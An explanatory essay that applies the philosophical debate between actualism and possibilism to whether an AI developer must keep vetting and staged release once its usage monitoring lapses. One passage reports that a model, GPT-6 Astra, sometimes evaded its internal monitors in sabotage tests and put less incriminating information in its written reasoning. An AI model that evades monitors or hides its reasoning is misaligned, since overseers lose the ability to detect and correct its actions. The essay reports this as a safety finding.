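# When one part of a safety package will not be kept up, must the other safeguards stay?

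## What is being asked?

Safety rules often require several measures together. For example, a swimming pool may open only if it has a fence and a lifeguard. An AI developer may release a powerful model only if it monitors how people use the model, limits who can access it and adds new users gradually. A package is a set of safeguards that someone must keep together for one activity, and a component is one of those safeguards.

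A component of a safety package lapses when the party responsible for it (its keeper) does not keep it up, whether from choice, inability or neglect. The question is whether the keeper must still maintain the remaining safeguards, meaning the components it could still keep. The commonsense answer tends to be yes, because some protection is better than none, but the package's designers may have built the rest of it around the missing part. Since the late 1960s, moral philosophers have debated problems with this structure, in which someone ought to do two things together, will not do one of them, and wonders whether to do the other. Most of their cases involve no machinery or software. Economists, engineers, regulators and courts have faced their own versions of the problem.

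### A release with three conditions

Suppose a developer has a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. It may release the model only if it monitors use, controls access and widens the release in stages. These terms may come from a regulator, a contract or the developer's own published safety policy. The developer starts with a few dozen vetted organisations, but then it becomes clear that the monitoring will stop. Must the developer keep vetting users and holding back the wider release?

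Real releases look much like this. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a launch that began with a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request, with a broader release to follow. The launch included monitoring and different levels of access. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said broader access to its most capable models would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

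Monitoring means automatically watching the model while people use it. In OpenAI's version, small AI systems called classifiers check the model's output as it is produced. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation, and can withhold the answer. A flag can also lead to a review of the whole account, which sometimes shows whether a person asking about a software flaw wants to fix it or exploit it when that is unclear from one conversation, as it often is.

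Access control works earlier, through rules about who may use the model, backed by identity checks and customer screening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, also includes under access control the closing of accounts that companies find are being used for crime.

Staged release means giving a model to a limited group first and enlarging the group later. It limits how many people could misuse the model while the developer learns how people use it, and it leaves more ways to respond if something goes wrong. It can also give defenders more time. OpenAI first limited a later model, GPT‑6 Astra, to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

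All three safeguards are there to prevent misuse, and the package includes all of them because each can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which got a model to break its own company's rules. A layered defence, or "defence in depth", puts several imperfect barriers in a row, so that an attempt that gets past one still has to get past the next. Similarly, vaccines, masks and hand-washing are not fully effective against infection alone, but together they cut the risk a good deal. OpenAI also argues for layers, writing that "No single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse."

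The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines defence in depth as the use of independent layers, so that the others still work when one fails. The three measures in the example are only partly independent. If they were fully independent, vetting and staging would be as useful after monitoring ended as before. Without monitoring, the developer can still screen a new customer, but it can hardly close the account of a criminal it has no means of noticing.

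Staged release also depends only partly on monitoring. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, gives "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring" as one example of a safety measure. Holding the release at a few dozen organisations limits exposure whether or not anyone is watching them, but the evidence for deciding when to admit the next thousand was to come from the monitoring. A developer that switches off its automated monitor would probably still get some evidence from user feedback, incident forms and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), which the chapter also counts as post-market monitoring.

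### Four ways for the monitoring to lapse

The developer may be unable to keep up the monitoring. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when a US export-control order required it to keep foreign nationals off two of its models. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. No existing component had lapsed; the government had added a new one that Anthropic could not supply. But the company faced the same choice about what to do with an incomplete package.

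A developer that could keep the monitoring up may decide not to, perhaps because it is short of computers and would rather use them for something else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra reports that the company monitors for misaligned behaviour (roughly, the model acting against what its developer or users intend) whenever outside customers have the model operate tools, and that this comes at "significant compute cost". In practice this case is often hard to tell from the previous one, because "we can't" so often means "we can't without giving up more than we are willing to". The difference still affects what one can fairly ask of the developer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), someone may fail to follow through because of a flawed character, but also because of ignorance, a lack of dexterity or an inability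 to understand some later step. Philosophers have concentrated on character, where much of their disagreement lies.

Often nobody knows whether the component will last. The developer's board may not have voted on next year's budget. Less obviously, the monitor may keep running while its value becomes doubtful. OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information into its written reasoning. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company also found the new model less likely overall to violate safety restrictions. The results therefore don't prove that the monitoring has failed, but they are a fair reason to be unsure of it. Philosophers writing on this question mostly set this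 kind of doubt aside. By convention, they assume that there is a fact about what a person would do, and not merely about what she might do. For a regulator looking at a developer's monitoring budget, estimating the odds that the monitoring will last may be the hardest part of the question.

Lastly, the monitoring may depend on someone other than the developer. Cloud providers and the platforms that host models have their own opportunities to manage risk. If a cloud company runs the model for some customers and stops passing on the records of their use, the developer has done its part but may be unable to restore the monitoring.

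### What becomes of the safeguards that remain

After one safeguard in a package lapses, a remaining one may still help, no longer help, or start to do harm.

One safeguard can still help when another is missing. On a warm day, a teacher should open the window for air and shut the door to keep out noise from the hallway. If the door is going to stay open, the open window still lets in air. The lesson goes better than it would with the window closed too, though not as well as it would with the door shut.

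A safeguard can become useless when another one is missing. Wrapping a chain around a bicycle wheel takes as much trouble without a padlock as with one, but it protects nothing. Similarly, the evaluation group METR pointed out in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the protections a developer puts around a released model are effective only while the developer keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, secure. A thief who runs a stolen copy doesn't go through the developer's customer checks.

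A case from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman illustrates the third state. Your former partner has invited you to their wedding. The best thing you could do is accept and be pleasant, and the second best is to decline. But if you accept, you will freely choose to get drunk and ruin the day for everyone, which is the worst outcome. Accepting is part of the best plan, but without the other part it is worse than doing neither. Staged release could turn out like this if the developer widened access on schedule and took the absence of reports as good news, when the reports had stopped only because nobody was looking.

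In the running example, how well a safeguard works without monitoring is therefore an open question, and the answer can differ between parts of a single measure. Screening new customers probably holds up better without monitoring than closing bad accounts does. Staying small holds up better than growing does. How much protection is left and how likely the monitoring is to fail have to be calculated.

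### What the developer could do

To ask whether the other safeguards "stay required" suggests a choice between keeping them and dropping them. The developer has five options:

- keep the rest, and go on vetting and staging without monitoring;
- drop the rest as well, and carry on with the release;
- add a replacement, some other safeguard that does the work monitoring did;
- restore the monitoring;
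- stop the activity, by withdrawing the model or suspending access to it.

Dropping the remaining safeguards can be reasonable, though it sounds reckless, because safeguards also burden people and continue to do so after they stop protecting anybody. Vetting keeps out some honest users, and filters block some harmless work. When Anthropic trained a new classifier to deal with a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards, the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Whether such burdens are justified depends on the state of the safeguard, so the bicycle chain and the classroom window need to be treated separately.

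Stopping has drawbacks too. OpenAI complained that restricting its preview to partners known to the government kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but a model that finds software flaws does help those who repair them. Withdrawing it leaves some flaws unrepaired, and attackers can find them by other means.

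A company can also combine these options by stopping temporarily to make time to restore the missing component. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access, then trained the new classifier, and brought Fable 5 back once the government had lifted its order. OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and used the pause to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment controls, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

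The vetting may still help without being enough for the developer to carry on with it alone. It may halve the risk and still leave it far too high. Under the European Commission's code, a developer may proceed only if it judges the overall risk acceptable, so it is not enough that each remaining safeguard does some good.

### Who is asking, and what they know

What the developer ought to do is a separate question from what an adviser should recommend or a regulator should demand, and from who deserves blame. In the wedding example, a friend who has seen you at other weddings may sensibly tell you to decline. That advice leaves open whether you ought to have accepted and behaved yourself, which you could have done. The other guests can also blame you for the drinking without first settling whether you should have come.

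Unlike the friend, a regulator can enforce its demands, within limits. The US government could restrict GPT‑5.6 Sol to customers it had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. It could not make a developer's monitoring work by the same means. Other developers will also read the regulator's terms, so it has to consider how they will respond to its treatment of the first lapse.

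Whether a developer is to blame is a separate question from whether it must withdraw its model. A developer that loses its monitoring through no fault of its own may still have to withdraw the model. Similarly, developers who sign the Commission's code must report serious incidents, but under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Even when the question is only about the developer, "ought" has two senses. What the developer objectively ought to do depends on all the relevant facts, including those it does not know, while what it ought to do in the evidence-based sense depends on what its evidence supports. (Philosophers often call the second sense "subjective", and some tie it to what the person actually believes.) Suppose all the developer's evidence indicates that the monitoring will end on Friday, but an engineer is about to find a cheap way to keep it going. The developer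 objectively ought to plan for the package to stay whole, but in the evidence-based sense it ought to plan for a lapse.

The debate about the wedding and similar cases usually uses the objective sense, although the same disputes arise in both senses. Safety decisions have to be based on evidence, and the parties do not have the same evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems. A developer and its regulator can therefore both reason well about the same lapse and still disagree about whether the vetting should continue.

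## Does a duty to keep the whole package include a duty to keep each part?

There is a short argument that the developer must keep staging its release whatever happens to the monitoring. The developer ought to monitor and stage. If someone ought to do two things together, they ought to do each of them. So the developer ought to stage. The argument doesn't depend on whether the monitoring will continue, so it seems to apply even when we know the monitoring will stop.

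The second step is the distribution principle: if one ought to do A and B, then one ought to do A and one ought to do B. People rely on it all the time without noticing. If you ought to feed the cat and lock the back door before you leave, it would be odd to deny that you ought to feed the cat. The first step is also hard to shake while the developer could still monitor, because people don't cancel a duty by deciding to ignore it. (If the developer has become unable to monitor, it no longer has a duty to do both, and the argument doesn't get started.)

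### Where the principle caused trouble

Philosophers began to argue about the principle because of a puzzle about utilitarianism, roughly the view that people ought to do whatever brings about the most good. In a two-page article, *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that the view contradicts itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he combined the distribution principle with the claim that a person ought to do an act if and only if it would bring about a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative. In the case of the teacher with the window and the door, distribution means that the teacher ought to open the window and ought to shut the door. But then each act would have to do more good than the other, which is impossible.

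Lars Bergström replied that two acts are alternatives only if nobody could do both, so there was no need to compare opening the window with shutting the door. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal gave each act a time. On their view, opening the window at nine o'clock and shutting the door a minute later each have to do more good than anything else the teacher could do at that time. They also held that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best set of acts open to the person, an early form of what is now called possibilism.

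In 1972 Harold Zellner showed that specifying when each act happens doesn't remove the contradiction. In his example, the best thing Tom can do is commute to campus and teach his classes. The second best is to lend his car to two people so they can go on a date. The worst is to commute and then skip class, which is what he would do if he commuted. Tom ought to commute and teach, so by distribution he ought to commute. But commuting would turn out worse than lending the car, so by the utilitarian claim he ought not to commute. Zellner gave up the utilitarian claim, while some later philosophers gave up distribution.

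### Professor Procrastinate

Most of the later debate has been about a case that Holly Goldman, who now publishes as Holly Smith, introduced in 1978. A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper that the student will soon present as a job talk. From best to worst, the professor could do the following:

1. agree and review the paper, after which the student gets a first-rate job offer;
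2. decline, so that the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job offer;
3. agree and not review the paper, after which the student gets no job offer.

If Procrastinate agreed to review the paper, nothing would prevent her from reviewing it, but she would choose not to. Should she agree?

Possibilists think she should, and actualists think she should decline. Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, define the two views roughly as follows:

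- **Possibilism:** a person ought to do an act if and only if it is part of the best complete course of action that she can now follow. A complete course runs from now until the last moment at which she can act. (If several courses tie for best, she ought to do only what they all include.)
- **Actualism:** a person ought to do an act if and only if she can do it, and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did not.

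The possibilist looks for the best course Procrastinate could follow, which is to agree and write the review. Agreeing is part of that course, so the possibilist concludes that she ought to agree. The actualist compares what would happen if she agreed with what would happen if she declined. The student would end up with no offer if she agreed and a second-rate one if she declined. A second-rate offer is better than none, so the actualist concludes that she ought to decline.

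Both sides accept that Procrastinate can agree and then write the review. They disagree about whether this ability is enough, given that she wouldn't write the review.

### Giving up distribution

Jackson and Pargetter, in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), defend a form of actualism that keeps part of the possibilist's answer. To decide what Procrastinate ought to do over the whole period, they compare complete courses of action, and conclude that she ought to agree and write the review. To decide only whether she ought to agree, they compare what would happen if she agreed with what would happen if she declined, and conclude that she ought to decline. They therefore accept that she ought to agree and write the review but deny that she ought to agree, and so reject the distribution principle.

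Jackson and Pargetter seem to have given Procrastinate duties that nobody could fulfil together, since she can't both decline the request and agree to it. That looks especially bad because they insist that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought. A blog post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), reprints their answer. Procrastinate ought to decline only because she would not write the review if she agreed. If she does agree and write it, that reason is false, and so it is false that she ought to have declined. She has then done everything she ought. Similarly, a developer that ought to drop its staging because it won't monitor could still monitor, and then it would have had no duty to drop the staging.

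This works when there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. According to the post, it fails when there are only probabilities. If Procrastinate is overwhelmingly likely not to write the review, an actualist will presumably still want her to decline. But if she agrees and then writes the review, it remains true that she was overwhelmingly likely not to, so the reason for declining still applies and she has broken a duty by producing the best outcome. *Probabilism* (2023) questions whether there are ever settled facts about what someone would freely do later. If there are none, this problem affects the standard cases too, and it certainly affects a developer whose board hasn't yet voted on the monitoring budget.

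*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* denies that anyone has a duty to perform a sequence of acts. On this view, Procrastinate ought to decline, and it would merely be desirable for her to agree and then write the review. This removes the conflict, but it is awkward for anyone who designs safety packages, because keeping a package means doing several things over months or years. If there are no duties to carry out sequences, there was never a moral duty to keep the package.

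### Duties to take the necessary means

Kiesewetter, in *Contrary-to-Duty Scenarios, Deontic Dilemmas, and Transmission Principles*, defends what he calls the transmission principle, which is closely related to distribution. Under this principle, if you ought to do something, you also ought to take any necessary means to it. The two principles usually give the same answer for safety packages, since a developer can't run a staged and monitored release without staging it.

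The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher John Broome. You ought to see your doctor today, and to do that you have to take the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would sit at home feeling anxious instead of going, and get nothing done. It seems that you ought to see the doctor and also that you ought to go to work.

Kiesewetter thinks you can't have both duties. He argues that when people deliberate, they use "ought" for their conclusion about what to do, and that it is irrational to conclude that you ought to do something and then not intend to do it. Suppose you ought to see the doctor and ought to go to work, and you know this and know that you can't do both. Either you fail to intend something you believe you ought to do, or you intend two things that you know you can't combine. Either way, you are irrational. Kiesewetter finds it absurd that true beliefs about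 your duties could force you to be irrational, so he concludes that all of a person's duties must be ones she could fulfil together.

White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that you were already irrational, because you judge that you ought to see the doctor but can't bring yourself to do it. Your belief that you ought to go to work is a response to that weakness, and the duty to go to work would disappear if you formed a firm intention to see the doctor. Kiesewetter answers first that the person need not be weak-willed. She may not believe that she ought to see the doctor, and actualists would still say she ought to go to work. Second, a belief can be a response to one mistake and also the source of another, so being irrational once is no reason to expect that believing the truth will make you irrational again.

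They also disagree about how reasons work. Kiesewetter's original principle was that a reason to do one thing is an equally strong reason against doing anything that rules it out. If you can't both see the doctor and go to work, your reasons for seeing the doctor are equally strong reasons against going to work. White describes a country doctor with two patients about to give birth at home, too far apart for her to help both. She has more reason to go to the first, who is in more danger, but she is tired and has decided to go home to bed. She can't defend ignoring the second patient by saying that the first needed her more.

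White concludes that your reasons for a better option count against a lesser one only if you would give up the lesser one to take the better. By the same reasoning, a developer that has given up on monitoring can't justify its staged rollout by what monitoring would reveal between stages. It may have other reasons to stage the rollout, but they would have to rest on what staging does on its own.

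Kiesewetter replies that the tired doctor has the reason but can't act on it. To stay away from the second patient for the sake of the first, she would have to intend to help the first, and she knows she won't. He does narrow his principle, but because of a different problem. If two ticket counters are equally good, being able to buy your ticket at one is no reason against buying it at the other. He thinks the narrower principle still supports transmission.

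I think Kiesewetter's argument about irrationality is stronger than White's reply, but it shows only that you can't have both duties, not which one to give up. Goldman's first theory, from 1976, was a form of actualism without clashing duties. On this theory, Procrastinate starts with what she can do right now, chooses what would in fact lead to the best results, and only then considers her next step. So she ought to decline, and because she has no duty to agree and write the review, the theory is consistent with the distribution principle. But her unwillingness to write the review then frees her from any duty to write it, and Kiesewetter reports that this consequence eventually led Goldman to abandon the theory. Someone who thinks that the developer ought not to stage without monitoring therefore has to give up either the distribution principle or the duty to keep the whole package.

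### When the two views disagree about staging

The developer's case has the same structure. Suppose the developer could keep up the monitoring, but it will lapse whether or not the developer stages the release. The numbers below give the overall value of each option, counting costs and benefits, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better.

| What the developer does | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
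| Stages and monitors | 10 | 10 |
| Does neither | 4 | 4 |
| Stages without monitoring | 1 | 7 |

In the first case staging alone does harm, perhaps because customers take a gradual rollout as a sign that somebody is checking. The best course is worth 10 and includes staging, so possibilists conclude that the developer ought to stage. Actualists conclude that it ought not to, because staging would actually lead to an outcome worth 1 and not staging would lead to one worth 4. The case has the same structure as Professor Procrastinate, with staging in place of agreeing and monitoring in place of the review.

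Only one number is different in the second case. Possibilists again conclude, for the same reason, that the developer ought to stage. Actualists now compare 7 with 4 and reach the same conclusion.

Actualists leave the 10 out of their comparison, and possibilists leave out the 1 or 7. So if a safeguard belongs to the best package, possibilists always want it kept, and actualists want it kept whenever it would be better than nothing on its own. They give opposite answers only when the safeguard alone would be worse than nothing. If it would make no difference, actualists leave the choice open and possibilists still want it kept. The bicycle chain without its padlock is close to this case, though the trouble of wrapping it makes it slightly worse than nothing. For many real lapses, then, a developer and its critics can set aside the philosophical dispute and find out whether the remaining safeguard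 still helps.

The result doesn't cover safeguards outside the best package. Suppose the developer could have its staff phone every customer once a week. With the monitoring running, the calls would waste everyone's time, so they aren't part of the best course, and possibilists don't think the developer ought to make them. Without the monitoring, the calls might be well worth making, in which case actualists think the developer ought to make them.

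It also assumes that the only alternative to staging is an open release. Suppose the developer could also withdraw the model, and that withdrawing is worth 8 and staging alone is worth 7. If the developer wouldn't in fact withdraw, then not staging would lead to the open release, worth 4. By the definition above, the actualist has to conclude that the developer ought to stage, even though withdrawing would be better. Cohen and Timmerman discuss an example of the same problem. Dexter is in a room with Vince and two other innocent people, and if he didn't kill Vince he would kill the other two. An actualist who compares only killing Vince with not killing Vince has to conclude that Dexter ought to kill him, although Dexter could leave all three alone.

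Cohen and Timmerman propose comparing an act with every other act that rules it out. The developer then ought to withdraw the model, and actualists disagree with possibilists even though staging is better than nothing. Jackson and Pargetter would say that the answer depends on the question. Another blog post, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), treats the remaining disagreement as verbal, since everybody accepts that staging is better than an open release and that withdrawing is better than both. That is probably right as philosophy, but a regulator still has to word its orders carefully. If it tells a developer to stage the release, meaning "rather than open it to everyone", the developer may take this as permission to carry on.

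### Objections to possibilism

Possibilists can end up recommending the first step towards a disaster. In a harsher version of Procrastinate's case, the student who gets no offers dies by suicide. Possibilists still hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing remains part of the best course. Similarly, changing the 1 in the developer's first case to minus 1,000 would not change the possibilist's conclusion, as long as 10 is still the highest value.

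Possibilists usually reply that Procrastinate also has a conditional duty to decline if she won't write the review. That makes the view easier to accept, but the conditional duty then provides most of the practical guidance. A developer that knows its monitoring is ending has little use for a duty it could safely act on only if the monitoring continued.

Another objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well ought to tell her to decline, which suggests that she ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answered that advisers also have to do the best they can, and that sometimes the best advice is false. His example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should not tell him to turn right, but it doesn't follow that he ought to turn left.

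Feldman's example does show that good advice can differ from duty. But people who speak to the contrary child are steering him, not really advising him. Procrastinate's friend could tell her everything, including that she would never write the review, and still sincerely recommend that she decline. A regulator's advice to a developer is usually more like the friend's.

Christopher Woodard makes the same point with a case in which nobody else is at risk. Smith would benefit most from buying a plane ticket and taking the flight, but she is afraid of flying and wouldn't board if she bought the ticket. It is hard to believe that she ought to buy it anyway. Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding is within her control, just as it would be if a friend were waiting for her at the other end, so possibilists treat both cases alike. That is consistent, but it doesn't make it any more plausible that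 Smith should buy a ticket she won't use.

### Objections to actualism

The usual complaint about actualism is that it lets people escape duties through their own failings. Procrastinate has no duty to agree because she wouldn't follow through, while a more conscientious professor in the same position would have to agree. On this view, a developer could shed safety duties by being unreliable, which no regulator wants to encourage.

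Actualists answer that ignoring what Procrastinate would do is worse for the student. Jackson and Pargetter can also reply that, on their view, she still ought to agree and write the review. Similarly, a developer that stops monitoring still violates its duty to keep the package. It loses only the separate duty to stage, and only if staging alone does harm. This reply isn't available under Goldman's 1976 theory, because the duty to keep the package disappears too.

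Possibilists have a version of this problem too. Andy can play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and either way he can give his spare money to charity tomorrow. The two plans are equally good, but he will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilists have to permit the games, because playing them is part of one of his best plans. Actualists think he ought to read. A developer might likewise have two equally good plans for keeping its monitoring, one of which starts with signing a binding contract to pay for it. If the developer would stop paying without the contract, actualists think it ought to sign, while possibilists think it may follow either plan.

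The more disturbing objection is that actualists sometimes have to recommend terrible acts. Suppose a murderer would kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists conclude that he ought to kill one person today. Jackson and Pargetter can add that this killing violates his duty to kill no one over the two days, but their view still implies that he ought to do it.

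Cohen and Timmerman try to identify what has gone wrong. In their example, a sadistic doctor, Suzy, can cure her patient completely with two shots of one drug or partially with two shots of another. Any other combination, or no shots at all, will kill him. If she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second shot, but if she started the partial cure, she would finish it. She is actually going to give him no shots. Actualists conclude that she ought to start the partial cure.

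They don't excuse Suzy from giving a first shot on the ground that she isn't going to give one. If she controls both shots equally, why should the fact that she wouldn't give the second excuse her from starting the complete cure? The same question applies to the developer. Nobody would accept "we aren't going to stage" as a reason why it need not stage, and "we aren't going to monitor" is hardly a better reason if it controls its monitoring just as fully.

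Timmerman (2019) prefers a mixed view, which is possibilist about what makes an act right and actualist about how to decide what to do. A developer could use possibilism to judge its record and actualism to plan next month's release. The mixed view explains why both positions seem plausible, but it means a developer can follow the correct decision procedure and still do the wrong thing.

### Two lapses at the same moment

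Goldman's two traffic cases, also from 1978, show where actualist reasoning clearly goes too far. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. Changing lanes there is illegal and would disrupt traffic, but she is going to do it anyway. If she changes lanes without accelerating, she will disrupt traffic more than if she also accelerates. If she accelerates without changing lanes, she will hit the truck. It seems Jones ought to accelerate, given that she is going to change lanes.

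The second case adds that Jones is not going to accelerate, whether or not she changes lanes. Given that, she ought to stay in her lane, since changing lanes slowly is worse than staying behind the truck. But she is still going to change lanes, and given that, she ought to accelerate. So she ought to stay in her lane and she ought to accelerate. If she did both, she would drive into the back of the truck, the worst of her four options.

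| What Jones does | Rank |
|---|---|
| Stays in lane, doesn't accelerate | Best |
| Changes lanes and accelerates | Second |
| Changes lanes, doesn't accelerate | Third |
| Stays in lane and accelerates | Worst |

Jones is deciding at the same moment whether to change lanes and whether to accelerate, so it is a mistake to treat either choice as fixed when judging the other. Goldman's remedy is to judge whole combinations of simultaneous acts. Jones ought to stay in her lane and not accelerate, and she can do that by choosing to.

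Now imagine a board that votes on staging and monitoring at the same meeting. As in the first case above, both together are worth 10, neither is worth 4, and staging alone is worth 1. Let monitoring alone be worth 2, because an open release would produce more alerts than the staff could read. The board is about to cut both. One director argues that staging is pointless without monitoring, since 1 is less than 4. Another argues that monitoring is pointless without staging, since 2 is less than 4. Each has the arithmetic right, and if the board accepts both arguments it will settle for 4 when a single vote would have secured 10. It can't use either cut to excuse the other, because it is choosing both. (Things are different if separate organisations control the two safeguards and neither can count on the other.)

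A commenter on *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) says that few people now accept actualism about simultaneous acts, and that even Jackson has come to reject it. The comments also show that the distribution principle remains in dispute. Suppose that an evil man ought to raise both hands, that raising only the left is the worst thing he could do, and that he raises only the left. The commenter insists that he ought to raise his left hand. The post's author thinks no one could take comfort in his having done at least one thing he ought. One can accept distribution and still agree that this is no comfort. A board that keeps staging and cuts monitoring has done one of the two things it ought to do, but in the first case it has also chosen the worst option available.

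Jones makes her two choices at the same time, but a developer usually doesn't. It plans the rollout this month and may drop the monitoring next spring. If it could secure next spring's monitoring today, say by paying for the year in advance, the later lapse looks much like something it is choosing now. The lapse looks more like a fact it has to plan around if nothing it decides today would keep the monitoring going. Securitists, who hold that people ought to do what belongs to the best course they can now make sure of, make this distinction.

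## Does it matter that the keeper could maintain the missing part but will not?

Possibilists and actualists disagree only about developers that could monitor but won't. Under the rule that philosophers call "ought implies can", a developer that is unable to monitor has no duty to do so, and both sides agree that it should choose the best option without monitoring. In the case where staging alone is worth 1 and doing neither is worth 4, both would drop the staging.

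The fact that someone won't do something doesn't show that they can't, though the two are easily confused. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, discusses critics who reject a theory of justice because no society will ever live up to it. He replies that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, but he isn't going to. The critics might answer that some people are too selfish to bring themselves to do what they should. Estlund imagines Bill, who dumps his rubbish and pleads that he can't bring himself to stop. Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness, and would simply give up trying, so nobody would excuse him. This would be true even if everyone alive made the same plea, because it wouldn't excuse any of them either.

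A developer might likewise say that no company in its position would keep paying for monitoring. Even if that's true, it doesn't show that the developer can't pay. If paying would ruin the company, the duty may have been too demanding in the first place, but then the developer should argue that the cost is too high.

### What the keeper can make sure of today

Bill could take his rubbish out this minute, but monitoring goes on for months. A developer may be able to take each step when the time comes without being able to guarantee today that it will take them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman distinguished two senses of ability in 1978 that apply here. In the first sense, a person can do something later if she can take the first step now and, after each step, could take the next. In the second sense, she can do it later only if wanting now to do it would lead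 to her doing it. Goldman came to prefer the second sense for moral principles, because an instruction is of no practical use to people who won't follow it no matter what they intend now.

Securitists base their view on the second sense. For a safety package, their one test is whether the keeper could, by deciding now, make sure that the component stays in place.

Suppose two developers face the case above, in which using both safeguards is worth 10, using neither is worth 4, and staging alone does harm. The first could sign a contract today with a firm that would run the monitor for the whole release, but it would rather spend the money on something else. Securitists think it ought to sign the contract and stage the release, because it can guarantee the outcome worth 10. The second developer's managers are willing to monitor, but new managers will take over next spring and cut the monitoring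 whatever the present ones decide. The present managers can guarantee at best the outcome worth 4, so on the securitists' view they ought not to stage. Possibilists would tell both developers to stage. Securitism seems better here, because only the first developer can secure the monitoring, and it can do so just by signing a contract.

Douglas Portmore, a leading securitist, adds two refinements. First, a person need not be able to intend every step in advance. A new student may be able to secure a doctorate although she can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied. Likewise, a developer need not know which attacks its monitor will face in the spring. Second, the plan must not depend on an attitude the person ought not to have. Suppose Doug will eat a healthy dinner instead of pizza only if he convinces himself at two o'clock that his life depends on it. Portmore doesn't think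 Doug has to convince himself of this. A board would be in the same position if it could keep itself paying only by believing in an imaginary threat.

The second developer's managers should check whether they really have no way to ensure that the model is withdrawn if the monitoring stops. They might write into every customer's contract that access ends when the monitoring does, or give an outside body the power to switch the model off. If either would work, the present managers have more control than they thought.

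If a person can't now settle what she will do later, securitists treat her later conduct much as they would treat somebody else's. That is an odd way for a person to think about herself next year, but less odd for a company, whose managers may well be different people by then. Critics complain that securitism, like actualism, excuses too much. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, point out that going to the wedding is easy for the jealous guest today, and that staying sober would be easy for her once she was there. Similarly, the second developer could easily stage the release now and could easily monitor it in the spring, yet securitists conclude that it has no present duty to do both.

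### Duties that begin when another duty fails

Most people want to be able to tell a developer that it ought to monitor, but that if it won't, it should at least do something else. Logicians call this second, conditional duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, and they have found such duties surprisingly hard to state without contradicting themselves.

Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to describe the problem, in 1963, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has a version in which a manager ought to review the budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval. If she doesn't, she ought not to submit it. In the example, she doesn't review it.

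These four statements look consistent. But the first two seem to imply that she ought to submit the budget, since she would submit it if she did everything right, and the last two imply that she ought not to. A staged release can produce the same puzzle. The developer ought to monitor, and if it monitors, it ought to admit more customers on schedule. If it doesn't monitor, it ought not to admit them, and in fact it doesn't monitor.

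James Forrester published a more alarming puzzle in 1984, and *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) goes through the steps. Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does, he ought to kill him gently. Smith will kill Jones, so he ought to kill him gently. Under a standard rule of the logic of "ought", a close relative of the distribution principle, if you ought to do something, you ought to do whatever it necessarily involves. Killing gently necessarily involves killing, so Smith ought to kill Jones.

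A regulator could make the same mistake. It might tell a developer that it ought to admit only vetted customers if it runs the model without monitoring. Serving only vetted customers in this way still involves running the model without monitoring, but nobody should be able to turn an instruction about limiting the damage into a duty to do that.

Logicians have tried changing how "ought" works, changing how "if" works, and adding times or agents to the statements. One standard approach, which Pummer (2019) describes in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, is to rank a person's options, cross out the ones she isn't going to take, and choose the best of the rest. "If Smith is going to kill Jones, he ought to kill him gently" then means only that killing gently is the best option left. It doesn't follow that Smith ought unconditionally to kill Jones gently, because he could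 still choose not to kill him.

### Why making do does not cancel the duty to restore

Estlund calls a requirement "concessive" if it takes some wrongdoing for granted. In the case he calls Build and Comply, justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but the society won't comply even if it builds them. It doesn't follow that the society ought to build them, and arguably it ought not to. For example, a public register of AI accidents would be useful if developers reported honestly, but if they wouldn't, an almost empty register might do more harm than none, because people would think there had been few accidents.

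The duty not to build arises only because the society fails to comply, while the duty to build and comply stays in force whatever the society does. Estlund therefore treats concessive requirements, such as the duty not to build, as subordinate.

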